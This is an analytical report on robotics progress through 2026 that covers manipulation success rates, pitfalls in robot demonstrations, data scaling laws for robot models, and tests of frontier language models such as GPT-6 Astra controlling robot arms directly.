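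Roboticists put the success rate of these robots at over 99%, and Rivière and Denain thought it might be as high as 99.9%. By December 2026, the Stretch fleet was unloading about 800,000 boxes a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). People would have to deal with about 8,000 of those boxes a week if the robots failed on 1% of them, and about 800 if they failed on 0.1%.

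DYNA Robotics' 24-hour napkin-folding run, with its 99.4% success rate, is the most quoted result in laundry. In this internal test, the robot folded more than 700 napkins according to SiliconANGLE (2025), or more than 850 according to *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025). Even at 850, it took about 100 seconds per napkin. The company's press release, carried by RoboticsTomorrow (2025), puts this at 60% of human throughput, which implies that a person needs a full minute to take a napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin. That seems slow for a person, so the comparison may flatter the robot.

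Dyna's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and the clients accepted 99% of them. But a later test shows how much such figures depend on a familiar setting. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) reported that DYNA-1, the model behind the napkin run, and its successor DYNA-2 both completed 99.9% of their tasks in real-world evaluations. At a customer's site that neither model had been specifically trained for, the customer found only 46% of DYNA-1's work good enough, compared with 87% of DYNA-2's.

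Rivière and Denain give Physical Intelligence's success rates for folding laundry as 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. In the tests described in the company's paper, *π∗0.6* (2025), the robot had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it. For the harder test, the robot trained on 11 types of clothing, but the researchers measured its success on only one of them, a button-up shirt, with a limit of 500 seconds. The 75% figure is therefore the success rate for the button-up shirt, not for jeans or for difficult clothes in general.

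The paper also reports a 97% success rate under a strict rule that the collar must end up centred and facing upwards. In that test, the robot folded a single orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table.

### Half the time is the easy part

Physical Intelligence did much worse on tasks someone else chose. Benjie Holson, the roboticist interviewed by Scientific American, had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, such as turning a sock inside out, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, with the average attempt getting 72% of the way through the task. The robot was physically unable to do two of the hardest chores. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules did not allow.

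These results are more impressive than 52% sounds. The company collected less than nine hours of data for most of the chores and didn't use its best methods for improving reliability. A standard vision-language model with no earlier robot training completed none of the chores after being given the same training.

Other average success rates are even lower. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its headline figure from Stanford's AI Index. Such an average is hard to interpret without the list of tasks, and Physical Intelligence had the advantage of training its model on each chore beforehand.

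A robot that learns only by copying people tends to get stuck at around this level. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the post announcing the laundry model, explains why. The robot makes a small mistake, such as gripping a cup slightly too low. This puts it in a situation slightly unlike any in its training data, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger. Demonstrations by skilled people contain few such situations, so the robot never learns to recover from them.

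To solve this, the company let the robot practise, using a method called Recap. An operator watches some attempts and takes over when the robot goes wrong, which produces examples of how to recover. The robot makes other attempts alone, and people mark each as a success or a failure. A second neural network learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Actions that bring the end closer than expected get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one. The robot model trains on both kinds, and engineers then instruct it to choose positive actions.

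Recap roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks and more than doubled successes per hour. The robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. But to reach a success rate of about 90% at folding and labelling cardboard boxes, it needed 1,920 practice attempts, and people had to judge the results and reset the scene.

### Ten centimetres off

Navigation became reliable before manipulation largely because it tolerates small errors. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but a gripper that is ten centimetres off will miss the glass it is reaching for.

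Navigation, like driving, mostly avoids the difficulty of touching things. In the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'*, Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, gives the example of a person picking up a cup of water, who already has a good idea of its weight, how hard to grip it, and whether it is slipping. Brady calls manipulation "almost a holy grail" of robotics. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thinks robots need something like skin to make progress. She may be right about the most delicate work, but Physical Intelligence's camera-only method worked for spreading peanut butter.

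Simulation also helps more with navigation than with handling objects. A robot can learn to drive around a simulated building and then do nearly the same thing in a real one. Cloth, food and wet dishes are much harder to simulate accurately.

As a result, robots were working in places people can hardly go, but they still struggled in kitchens, where no general-purpose robot had made a salad. Mining companies had thousands of autonomous trucks. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater drone, could inspect pipes 300 metres down. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had flown 72 times on Mars, where it had to control itself because radio signals take minutes to arrive.

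Navigation was still far from solved. Wheeled delivery robots sometimes got stuck in the middle of the road, and food delivery services covered only small zones in a few cities. Batteries also limited what robots could do. The best four-legged robots and most long-range drones ran for only about two hours per charge.

### Speed or transfer?

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain considered transfer the main obstacle. They argue that a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day, and that people won't mind if the laundry takes five times as long while they are out.

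This is convincing for homes but less so for businesses. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does 6.7 hours of human work, and one ten times slower does two. To match an eight-hour shift, a robot can be at most 2.5 times slower. Dyna's robots meet that standard. According to heise, they run up to 16 hours a day, which at 60% of human speed equals 9.6 hours of human work. A business could still buy a slower robot if it were cheap enough, but speed probably matters more than the review suggests.

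Transfer matters even more because homes keep changing, and owners won't want to retrain a robot every time they buy a new pan or rearrange the furniture. Warehouses mostly avoid this problem, but a robot that has learned only one task still has to compete there with scripted machines, which are usually faster and more reliable.

The evidence was mixed on how well robots could apply their skills in new situations. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model was trained on data from about 104 homes and could tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen, nearly as well as a model trained in those homes. Its successor folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. However, robots may handle a new room more easily than familiar objects in an unfamiliar state. Nobody had tested how well these robots dealt with dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher.

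Unfamiliar jobs were harder still. Without training for the specific task, π0.6 fully assembled a cardboard box only 20% of the time, according to notes on the company's models at thisiscrispin.vercel.app. After practice, it succeeded about 90% of the time. A buyer who wants the robot to do a job it hasn't practised should expect a success rate closer to 20%.

Training a model on data from the company using it helped even when the task stayed the same. Weave, which uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold laundry, found that the robot needed half as many human interventions per load when the model's early training had included Weave's data (Physical Intelligence, 2026).

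Rus says cost is another reason robots are not in kitchens yet. At Davos in January 2026, she said that she could provide a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes, but "it might cost you half a million dollars". Cheaper robot hardware was already available, including 1X's $20,000 Neo. Rivière and Denain think a robot at about that price would find a large market if it could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. This suggests that the remaining obstacle was robots' ability to do the chores reliably.

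### How to read a robot demonstration

Playback speed is the first thing to check in a robot video, because companies often speed up their footage, by as much as ten times in the case of bedroom tidying. Skild AI varied the speed of a video in which its robot put earphones into their case, so viewers can't tell how long the job took. Cuts can also hide failures and resets. Figure's hour-long uncut video of a humanoid sorting packages is much better evidence than a short clip, even though the robot is about four times slower than a worker and its claimed accuracy is only 95%.

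Demonstrations may also depend on work people did before filming or off camera. Zippy's cooks had already peeled and cut the ingredients. The Berkeley shelf had special handles on its last plank. Tesla's Optimus dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin, but it didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin, tie it or carry it outside. In 1X's video of Neo watering plants, a person seems to have been controlling the robot.

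Remote help can be harder to spot in commercial use. Ultra, which uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack online orders, reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If this is a share of time, remote staff controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. That could still be a very good business, but someone has to be available to help the robot throughout the day.

Signs of task-specific training are easy to miss. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that it had trained on that particular lock. A viewer would naturally assume that the robot could use other keys too, because a person could. To show that it can, the company would have to test it on a lock brought by an outsider and report every attempt.

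Demonstrations can also understate what robots could do. The Robot Olympics results came from a quick project, and more training would probably have raised the success rate on many of the chores, so a poor result after a few hours of training is weak evidence that robots can't learn a task.

### Which grades have changed since February?

Laundry most deserves a higher grade. Two weeks after the review came out, Physical Intelligence published Weave's account of folding T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers at a San Francisco laundromat. Remote specialists still stepped in, but the robots were doing real work on a fairly wide range of clothes, which is enough for the pilot grade. Dyna's robots began rolling out at the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung in August after folding nearly 1,600 napkins a day, and they also fold towels for Best Western hotels, according to *Napkin-Folding Robot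 Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026).

Dyna's newer robot, Taku, does more of the job. In October the company showed it taking laundry from washer to shelf in an hour-long demonstration that Dyna says was autonomous and uncut. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the robot can pause its folding when a dryer finishes. Taku handled towels, so the demonstration doesn't show that it could handle a family's mixed laundry.

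Furniture assembly could arguably move up one grade, from early research to significant limits in the lab. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested a method in which many robots practise a task and pool what they learn. After 32 robots had practised, the model assembled a stool in 112 of 120 attempts (93%), compared with 63% after learning from demonstrations alone. But the robots had practised the task they were tested on, so the result doesn't meet the February requirement of building an unfamiliar piece.

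There is also a reasonable case for raising food delivery's grade from pilot to production. Wing, a drone company, has now made more than a million commercial deliveries, though not all were restaurant meals. DoorDash has unveiled its own drone and estimates that 80% of typical restaurant orders would fit the drone's size and weight limits. Whether food delivery deserves the higher grade depends on how widely available these services are, since limited availability was the main constraint in February.

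The assessment of how reliably robots could insert small objects should probably stay the same. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that DYNA-2 turned a lockbox key in 90% of attempts, but the February task required keys and locks that the robot hadn't trained on.

Cooking has not moved up either, despite some progress. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports Dyna's claim that the robot can chop vegetables, a job people did for earlier cooking robots. Chef Robotics' arms now fill meal trays on production lines, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026). But putting cooked food into a tray is more like warehouse picking than cooking.

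## Do robot models improve predictably with more data?

Language models improve predictably as the amount of training text grows. Engineers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of small models and use it to estimate how well a much larger one will predict text before paying to train it. If robot models follow a similar law, their progress will be easier to forecast, because it will depend mainly on how fast the training data grows and how much each doubling of the data improves performance.

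### The 100,000-year gap

Robotics has no equivalent of internet text. People wrote that text for each other, and AI companies later used it as training data. Training a robot model requires recordings that pair what a robot sees with how it should move, and until recently almost nobody had a reason to make them.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had produced in just under a year. At that pace, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

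Goldberg doesn't expect the pace to stay the same. He uses the figure to argue that companies should combine learning with conventional engineering, put robots to work soon, and collect data from them. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this.

### Five substitutes for the internet

Teleoperation data most closely matches what a robot model needs, because it includes a real robot's camera images and motor commands. But each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, adds that the recordings tend to be repetitive and cover few tasks and places.

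People can collect training data without a robot by doing chores with a hand-held gripper, similar to a robot's, while cameras record their movements. Xiaomi has more than 100,000 hours of this data from homes, shops, factories and offices. That was too much for people to label by hand, so a vision-language model described how the scene changed in each short clip, which took about two weeks.

First-person video needs only a camera, but it shows human hands instead of robot grippers. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to convert this video into robot data. Software tracks the hand, places a virtual gripper between the thumb and fingertips, erases the person's arm from the picture and draws a robot arm in its place. The Qwen team turned 1,933 hours of video into 24,808 hours of robot data by drawing 15 different pairs of arms. That is nearly two-thirds of the model's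 38,100 hours of data, but it still shows only 1,933 hours of human activity.

Simulation can produce data as fast as computers can run it, but it works better for walking and flying than for handling objects. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Deployed robots produce data as they work. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, from the itcanthink blog, is sceptical about this source. Customers want robots that succeed at least 97% of the time, and the easiest way to achieve that is to narrow the task, so a deployed robot rarely encounters anything new. The post cites a Xiaomi robot that took about four months to improve from 90.2% to 98% at fitting a nut, and calls this slow. Progress looks much faster when measured by failures,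 which fell from 9.8% to 2%, halving about every seven or eight weeks. The better objection is that fitting nuts probably won't teach a robot much about folding shirts.

### Can companies close the gap?

An earlier post on the same blog, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, is more optimistic. It assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens a second (tokens are the small units of data that models learn from) and that only a tenth of its time is useful. One robot would then need about 70,000 years to match the two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, an early open language model, and a thousand robots would need 70 years. The post assumes that simulation and human video each cut the time tenfold, bringing it to about eight months, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

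The last two factors account for most of the reduction from a lifetime to eight months, but the evidence for them is weak. They come from papers that mixed robot data with simulated or human data. The proportions of a mixture show how much other data the researchers added, not how much robot data it replaced. The post concedes that the two benefits may not combine.

There is better evidence that companies can collect data much faster than they did in 2025. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the American robotics startup Generalist, reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025. By April 2026, the company had more than half a million. That is over 50 times the dataset Goldberg had described eight months earlier, and five times what the chairman of ACE Robotics later estimated for the whole industry. Different definitions of robot data may explain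 some of the difference, because Generalist's base models learn from people wearing inexpensive recording devices, not from robots.

This growth was fast but not clearly exponential. In November the company was adding about 10,000 hours a week, and that rate would account for nearly all the growth up to April. If it kept up that rate, the company would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data, compared with 11 years if the total doubled every year.

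Robots may not need that much data. Xiaomi and the Qwen team both start with vision-language models that have already learned about words and objects from the internet, so they need robot data mainly to train movement. Frontier models that control robots directly may need even less robot data.

Some roboticists doubt that data alone would be enough even if the gap closed. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a conference debate from May 2025 in which Aude Billard argued that physical tasks vary without limit and that scaling up data without any underlying structure could produce brittle robots. Daniela Rus replied that physics gives clean models only for controlled environments. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes Russ Tedrake, who argued on the same side as Rus, as saying that solving robotics "may take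 decades". So someone can believe that data will eventually work without expecting it to work by 2029.

### What a power law means

Most scaling laws are power laws. For a robot's failure rate F and an amount of training data D, the law is:

F = k × D^(−α)

Here k is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the failure rate falls as data grows. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.3. Doubling the data then multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, which eliminates about a fifth of failures. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/0.3), or about 10 times the data, and cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,000 times the data.

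A power law in data is compatible with exponential progress over time, as long as companies can keep paying to double their data at a steady rate. If data doubles every year, failures halve about every 3.3 years (1 divided by 0.3), and if it grows tenfold every year, failures halve every year. A company that adds the same number of hours each week takes longer and longer to double its data, so its progress would slow down.

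### Success in unfamiliar rooms

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) was an early test of whether robots follow such laws. Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 research papers, 13% of which tested the effect of scale in some form. They fitted a separate curve to each test and concluded that robots improved along power laws with more data, larger models and more computing power, and did so faster than language models.

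These results were encouraging in 2024, but the evidence was limited. Sartor and Thompson accepted tests with as few as three data points. Their curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through almost any three points that level off. The results on computing power came from a single paper. The comparison with language is also doubtful, because the language studies measured errors in predicting text and the robot studies measured success at tasks.

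*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a much cleaner test. The researchers trained the same roughly 5-billion-parameter model on different fractions of about 20,000 hours of gripper data. They then gave every version the same further training on robots and tested it on four chores: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The model had trained on these chores, but in different rooms and with different objects.

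| Gripper data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

Failures fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours. That implies an exponent of about 0.3, close to the illustrative one, and the last doubling alone gives almost the same value. The estimate is rough because the researchers tested only four chores, probably with few attempts. When they varied the model's size, the success rates for storing shoes were 58%, 75% and 92%, which would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts.

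If the trend continued, the full 100,000 hours would raise the success rate to about 85%. Reaching 90% would take about 420,000 hours, which is less than Generalist already has. Reaching 99% would take about 900 million hours, or about 100,000 years.

The same exponent gives a rough estimate of how much more data could help in the near term. If robots fail at 25% of these chores at the start of 2027, doubling the data every year would reduce the failure rate to about 13% by the end of 2029. Increasing the data tenfold every year, roughly the pace that ACE Robotics has planned for its first two years, would reduce it to about 3%. Even the slower rate would be useful progress, but neither would make a robot reliable enough to handle fragile objects unsupervised.

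### How GEN-1 reached 99%

A robot can reach a 99% success rate on a narrow enough task without 100,000 years of data. Generalist compared three versions of its system on three jobs, and says it used only about one hour of robot data for each GEN-1 result.

| Job | No broad training first | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
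| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The jump from 19% to 64% is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot, because the two versions differ in whether the model first learned from those recordings. The jump from 64% to 99% is not mainly evidence about data, because the data slightly less than doubled between GEN-0 and GEN-1 while failures fell from 36% to 1%. With an exponent of 0.3, that much extra data would have cut failures only to about 30%. Even if failures were inversely proportional to the amount of data, they would have fallen only to around 19%.

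Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other changes. Generalist lists several, including better training methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. GEN-1 is also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0. Methods can improve faster than data can accumulate, but engineers can't calculate when the next good method will arrive, so this kind of progress is less predictable than a scaling law would suggest.

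The company also chose the jobs. It concedes that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on everything it has tried, and that some jobs would need even higher rates.

### When more data hardly helps

Hours of data from different robots aren't interchangeable, because two robots can record very different numbers for the same movement. For example, a push to the left may count as positive on one arm and negative on the other. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* argues that mixing such recordings makes them interfere with each other, so that extra data does not make the model more capable.

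The Qwen team's solution was to align the formats before adding more data. Their model describes movements relative to the camera, so that motions that look alike have similar numbers. It uses one template for every kind of robot, with blanks for any joints a robot lacks, and infers how each robot's body responds from what the robot has just done. With these changes, the model could learn from 38,100 hours of open robot datasets and human video, and it ranked first among general-purpose models in the RoboChallenge contest.

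Generalist likewise found that the quality and variety of data mattered more than the amount. It also found that its smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, stopped improving with more data, while its models with 6 and 7 billion parameters continued to improve. A scaling law measured on one model and dataset may therefore not apply to others.

More data also helps less when a task requires more precision. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on different numbers of demonstrations and varied how exact each task had to be. Failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations at every level of precision, but the exponent shrank as the tolerance tightened. The table shows how much extra data each exponent implies.

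| Simulated task | Tolerance | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg in a hole | 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| Putting a peg in a hole | 4 mm | 0.19 | about 40 times |
| Stacking narrow blocks | 10 mm | 0.26 | about 14 times |
| Stacking narrow blocks | 4 mm | 0.06 | about 100,000 times |
| Rolling a ball to a target | 200 mm | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Rolling a ball to a target | 35 mm | 0.07 | about 20,000 times |

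Xu and colleagues also found that each system has a limit on how tight a tolerance it can meet, and that the number of demonstrations needed rises ever more steeply as the tolerance approaches that limit. If P is the tolerance, c is the limit and N is the number of demonstrations, then log N rises in proportion to 1/(P − c). In the peg task, c was 2.35 mm, so no realistic amount of extra data would have got the same system much below that.

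Better equipment and better demonstrations did lower the limit. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, it rose to 3.85 mm. With a different demonstrator it fell to 1.27 mm, although the new demonstrator was much worse at the task. The original demonstrator nudged the peg into line before inserting it and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The new one inserted the peg directly and succeeded about half the time, but the robot learned only from the new demonstrator's successful attempts. The nudging was harder to learn from because it paired similar camera images with different movements.

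These experiments took place only in simulation, and the robots learned only by imitation. A robot that can practise might do better. But the results are a good reason not to assume that an exponent measured on tidying sofas also holds for plugging in cables.

### Predicting a movement and finishing a job

Many robot scaling laws describe prediction error rather than success at tasks. Prediction error is how far a model's output is from what happened in a recording. Researchers like it because a computer can calculate it in bulk, without expensive trials on robots. For example, the formula that Generalist published for GEN-0 is a power law for errors in predicting the next movement.

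Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will succeed more often. The error is an average over every moment of a task, so a 5 mm miss at a keyhole, which can make the task fail, counts no more than a harmless 5 mm miss in mid-air. Xu and colleagues decided against using prediction error as their main measure because it didn't reliably track success.

For the Meta study *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of different sizes to predict what a robot's cameras would see after each action. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters very accurately predicted the errors of models two and four times larger. Models with lower errors also performed better on simple movements in simulation.

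The link between computing power and performance was much weaker when the simulated robot had to reach around a kitchen appliance. Small models often beat large ones, apparently because they had been trained to look only two steps ahead. When Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps, performance again rose clearly with computing power. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of attempts to pick something up and place it elsewhere. The fitted curve was also close to its lower limit, which suggests that more computing power would achieve little without new data or methods.

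Generalist checked its prediction results on real robots, using comparisons in which the evaluators didn't know which model was which, and more data raised the success rate. Together with Xiaomi's test, this is reasonable evidence that data improves real performance as well as predictions. The evidence is stronger for new rooms than for new tasks. On RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of single-skill tasks but only 32% of longer tasks that combined skills in ways it hadn't seen. The previous best on those longer tasks was 15%, so progress is fast but starts from a low level.

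### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks thinks many companies are collecting the wrong data, in which case more of it won't solve the problem. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that skilled use of the hands depends on touch, which video doesn't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a woman needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it, and four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips.

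Neural networks learned speech, vision and language without anyone programming in how these things work, but Brooks disputes the usual claim that they learned from raw data. Engineers had already found ways to capture sound and pictures so that people far away could understand them, and writing had done the same for language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

Results since then count against the strongest version of this argument, starting with Physical Intelligence's camera-only work with keys and peanut butter. Xiaomi's model works from camera images, an instruction and the state of the robot's joints. After about ten hours of training on the task, it refilled a printer with paper in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for the best rival. A person would use touch to handle something as thin and floppy as paper.

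GEN-1's phone packing is weaker evidence against Brooks. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the project, advertises their "sensitive force feedback", so the robot may not have relied on vision alone. The people who recorded the training data could also feel what they were holding. Generalist says teleoperated movements are slower and less fluid partly because the operator lacks this feedback, which supports part of his case.

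The match experiment suggests that people can handle objects without touch, but much more slowly and less reliably. The woman did light the match, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. A better view can also replace some of the missing information, as the wrist camera did in the peg task. But when a robot's sensors don't record the information a task requires, more demonstrations from the same sensors are unlikely to help much.

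Brooks therefore seems to be wrong about printer paper, but he could still be right about matches, shirt buttons and other fine work in which the fingers hide the object from the camera. Even Tedrake, who argued for data in the 2025 debate, thinks robots need force and touch sensors. If they do, the data gap for those jobs is wider than the total hours suggest. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes nine open robot datasets but mentions force measurements in only one, which makes up about 3% of the model's training data.

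## Can general-purpose language models control robots?

The shortage of robot data would matter much less if a model could control a robot without training on any. Language models could not do this in 2022. Google's SayCan used one to split a chore into steps, such as fetching a rag to clean up a spill, but separate software had to produce every movement. A year later, Google trained a vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first VLA, and robot companies have been collecting demonstrations since. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a possible way to avoid collecting them. In September 2026, people connected OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra to robot arms and found that it could choose the gripper's positions itself.

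### Four routes from a chatbot to a robot

In direct control, a frontier model receives pictures from the robot's cameras and outputs numbers, such as a position and angle for the gripper. Conventional software then calculates how each joint has to turn to get there. A program called a harness passes the pictures and numbers back and forth. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) compares this to a model using a computer, which looks at the screen, decides where to click, and looks again.

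A frontier model can also write a control program. The program runs at full speed without waiting for the model, but it can handle only the situations its code covers.

With supervision, a robot model proposes movements, and the frontier model accepts, changes or replaces them, or just gives the robot model its next instruction.

A frontier model can also help by building simulations or setting up a robot model's training, without controlling the robot. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a researcher gave Astra camera recordings and movement data from a real robot. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene in a simulator and estimated its physical properties, so that the simulator could replay the robot's movements.

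The blogger who in August called AI and robotics weakly coupled also described ways for frontier models to bypass the slow collection of robot data without controlling robots. Models above some threshold of ability might make simulations accurate enough to replace most real practice, or work out robot movements from ordinary video. Progress could therefore be much faster than a scaling law fitted to robot data predicts.

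The same post gave reasons for doubt. Robots might need physical data that people can collect only slowly. Coding agents were already very useful in neighbouring fields but hadn't noticeably sped up robotics. Robot models might also become good enough by the usual methods first, making the shortcut irrelevant. Astra came out within weeks and provided an early test of the argument, though it mostly tested direct control. There is still much less evidence about simulation and video.

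If direct control works, it could also spread unusually fast. Robot makers currently tailor a model to each type of robot and run it on the machine, which takes a lot of engineering. The MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola points out that a frontier model works more like a puppeteer, controlling the robot from the cloud. A robot with an internet connection might need only a software update that lets the model read its sensors and send it commands. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects the main change to be how quickly existing robots become more intelligent, since language models still control any particular robot much less well than a dedicated system does.

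People have already used Astra to control a $150 hobby arm, a two-armed laboratory robot and simulated humanoids, which supports Isola's point about variety. But somebody had to build a harness for each. The open connection that lets Astra control a robot could also let a hacker control it.

### The state of things in July

Anthropic's July 2026 study gives a good picture of frontier models just before Astra. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models on toy problems such as balancing a pendulum, on a simulated quadruped and humanoid, and on a simulated arm in a kitchen. The average score, which combines most of the results across several methods of control, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models were clearly better, but the average covers such different skills that a tripled score doesn't mean a model was three times as useful.

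The models were still very poor at controlling the arm directly. Each made 200 attempts at kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and success rates ranged from zero to 5.5%. Newer models got further before failing, and more often reached and touched the right object.

The models' main weakness seems to have been judging where things were. Longer reasoning made little difference for most of them, but a simple pointing tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks. The tool let the model move a red X over the picture from the gripper's camera and find out what was under it and how far away it was. A compass heading similarly helped models steer the quadruped.

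Even when supervising a robot model, every frontier model did worse on familiar tasks than the robot model would have done alone. Mythos Preview overrode the robot model too often. It was more useful on three new tasks that the robot model never completed by itself, and it was the only frontier model to solve a significant portion of them.

The models also showed poor spatial judgment in trials on a real quadruped. No model could guide the robot around a loop of office corridors. One robot walked into a trash can that the model had judged to be out of the way, caught its leg and dragged the can for a couple of metres. Another headed for a glass door because the model had seen the target's reflection in it.

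### Nineteen blocks and two puzzle pieces

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model's abilities in computer use, software and science, but its demonstrations also included 3D models, such as one of a car transmission. Williams says this jump in spatial reasoning made people wonder about using Astra with robots. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee posted a video in which Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra compared each painting with the reference picture, and the fifth was remarkably good.

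A painting can look good despite small errors, so it is a weak test of precision. In trials by Robocurve, reported by 机器之心, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. With so few attempts, the true success rates could be as low as about 75% for the block and as high as about 32% for the puzzle piece, but the block's rate is still clearly higher. Both tasks require the model to understand the instruction, find the object and pick it up, but fitting the puzzle piece also requires precise alignment and control of force.

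The data company Toloka compared different ways of using Astra on a real two-armed robot (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). The easier test had one object and one container. In the harder test, the robot had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Each test used 20 fixed scenes.

| How Toloka used Astra | Easier test | Harder test |
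|---|---|---|
| Astra wrote the control program | 60% | 30% |
| Astra chose from a menu of ready-made movements | 25% | not reported |
| Astra controlled the arms directly | not reported | 90% |

Direct control succeeded in 18 scenes, compared with six for the written program, a difference too large to be luck. The program was good at identifying the right object but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because its code didn't cover them. The comparison somewhat favors direct control, since a single engineer built the program with Astra in a couple of evenings and more work would probably have improved it. Still, Toropov estimates that a similar program used to take several engineers several months, so Astra also greatly reduced the work needed for conventional robot programming.

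In a larger comparison from Nvidia, Astra had a 74.8% success rate on the simulated RoboLab-120 benchmark, while specialised robot models scored 51%. Astra's score depended on running it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, Astra scored 66.3% when it generated the robot's actions directly, which is still higher than the specialised models' score.

Some reactions went further than these numbers justify. RoboLab-120 shows that harder benchmarks still had plenty of room for improvement, but Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that switching his lab's robot software to Astra had raised all its benchmarks to about 99% overnight. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reports a more careful observation from Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University who tried Astra on the day it became available. Xu observed that earlier upgrades to language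 models hadn't let robots do anything new, but Astra made some previously impossible tasks possible.

### Does the robot model still have a job?

The humanoid maker Galbot tested Astra with and without a robot model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The table shows results on three sets of ten simulated tasks, from Galbot Team (2026), *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*.

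| Tasks | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm (success rate) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Harder two-armed tasks, such as folding clothes (success rate) | 26% | about 16% | 48% |
| Tasks for robot hands with fingers (score out of 100) | 17 | 44 | 62 |

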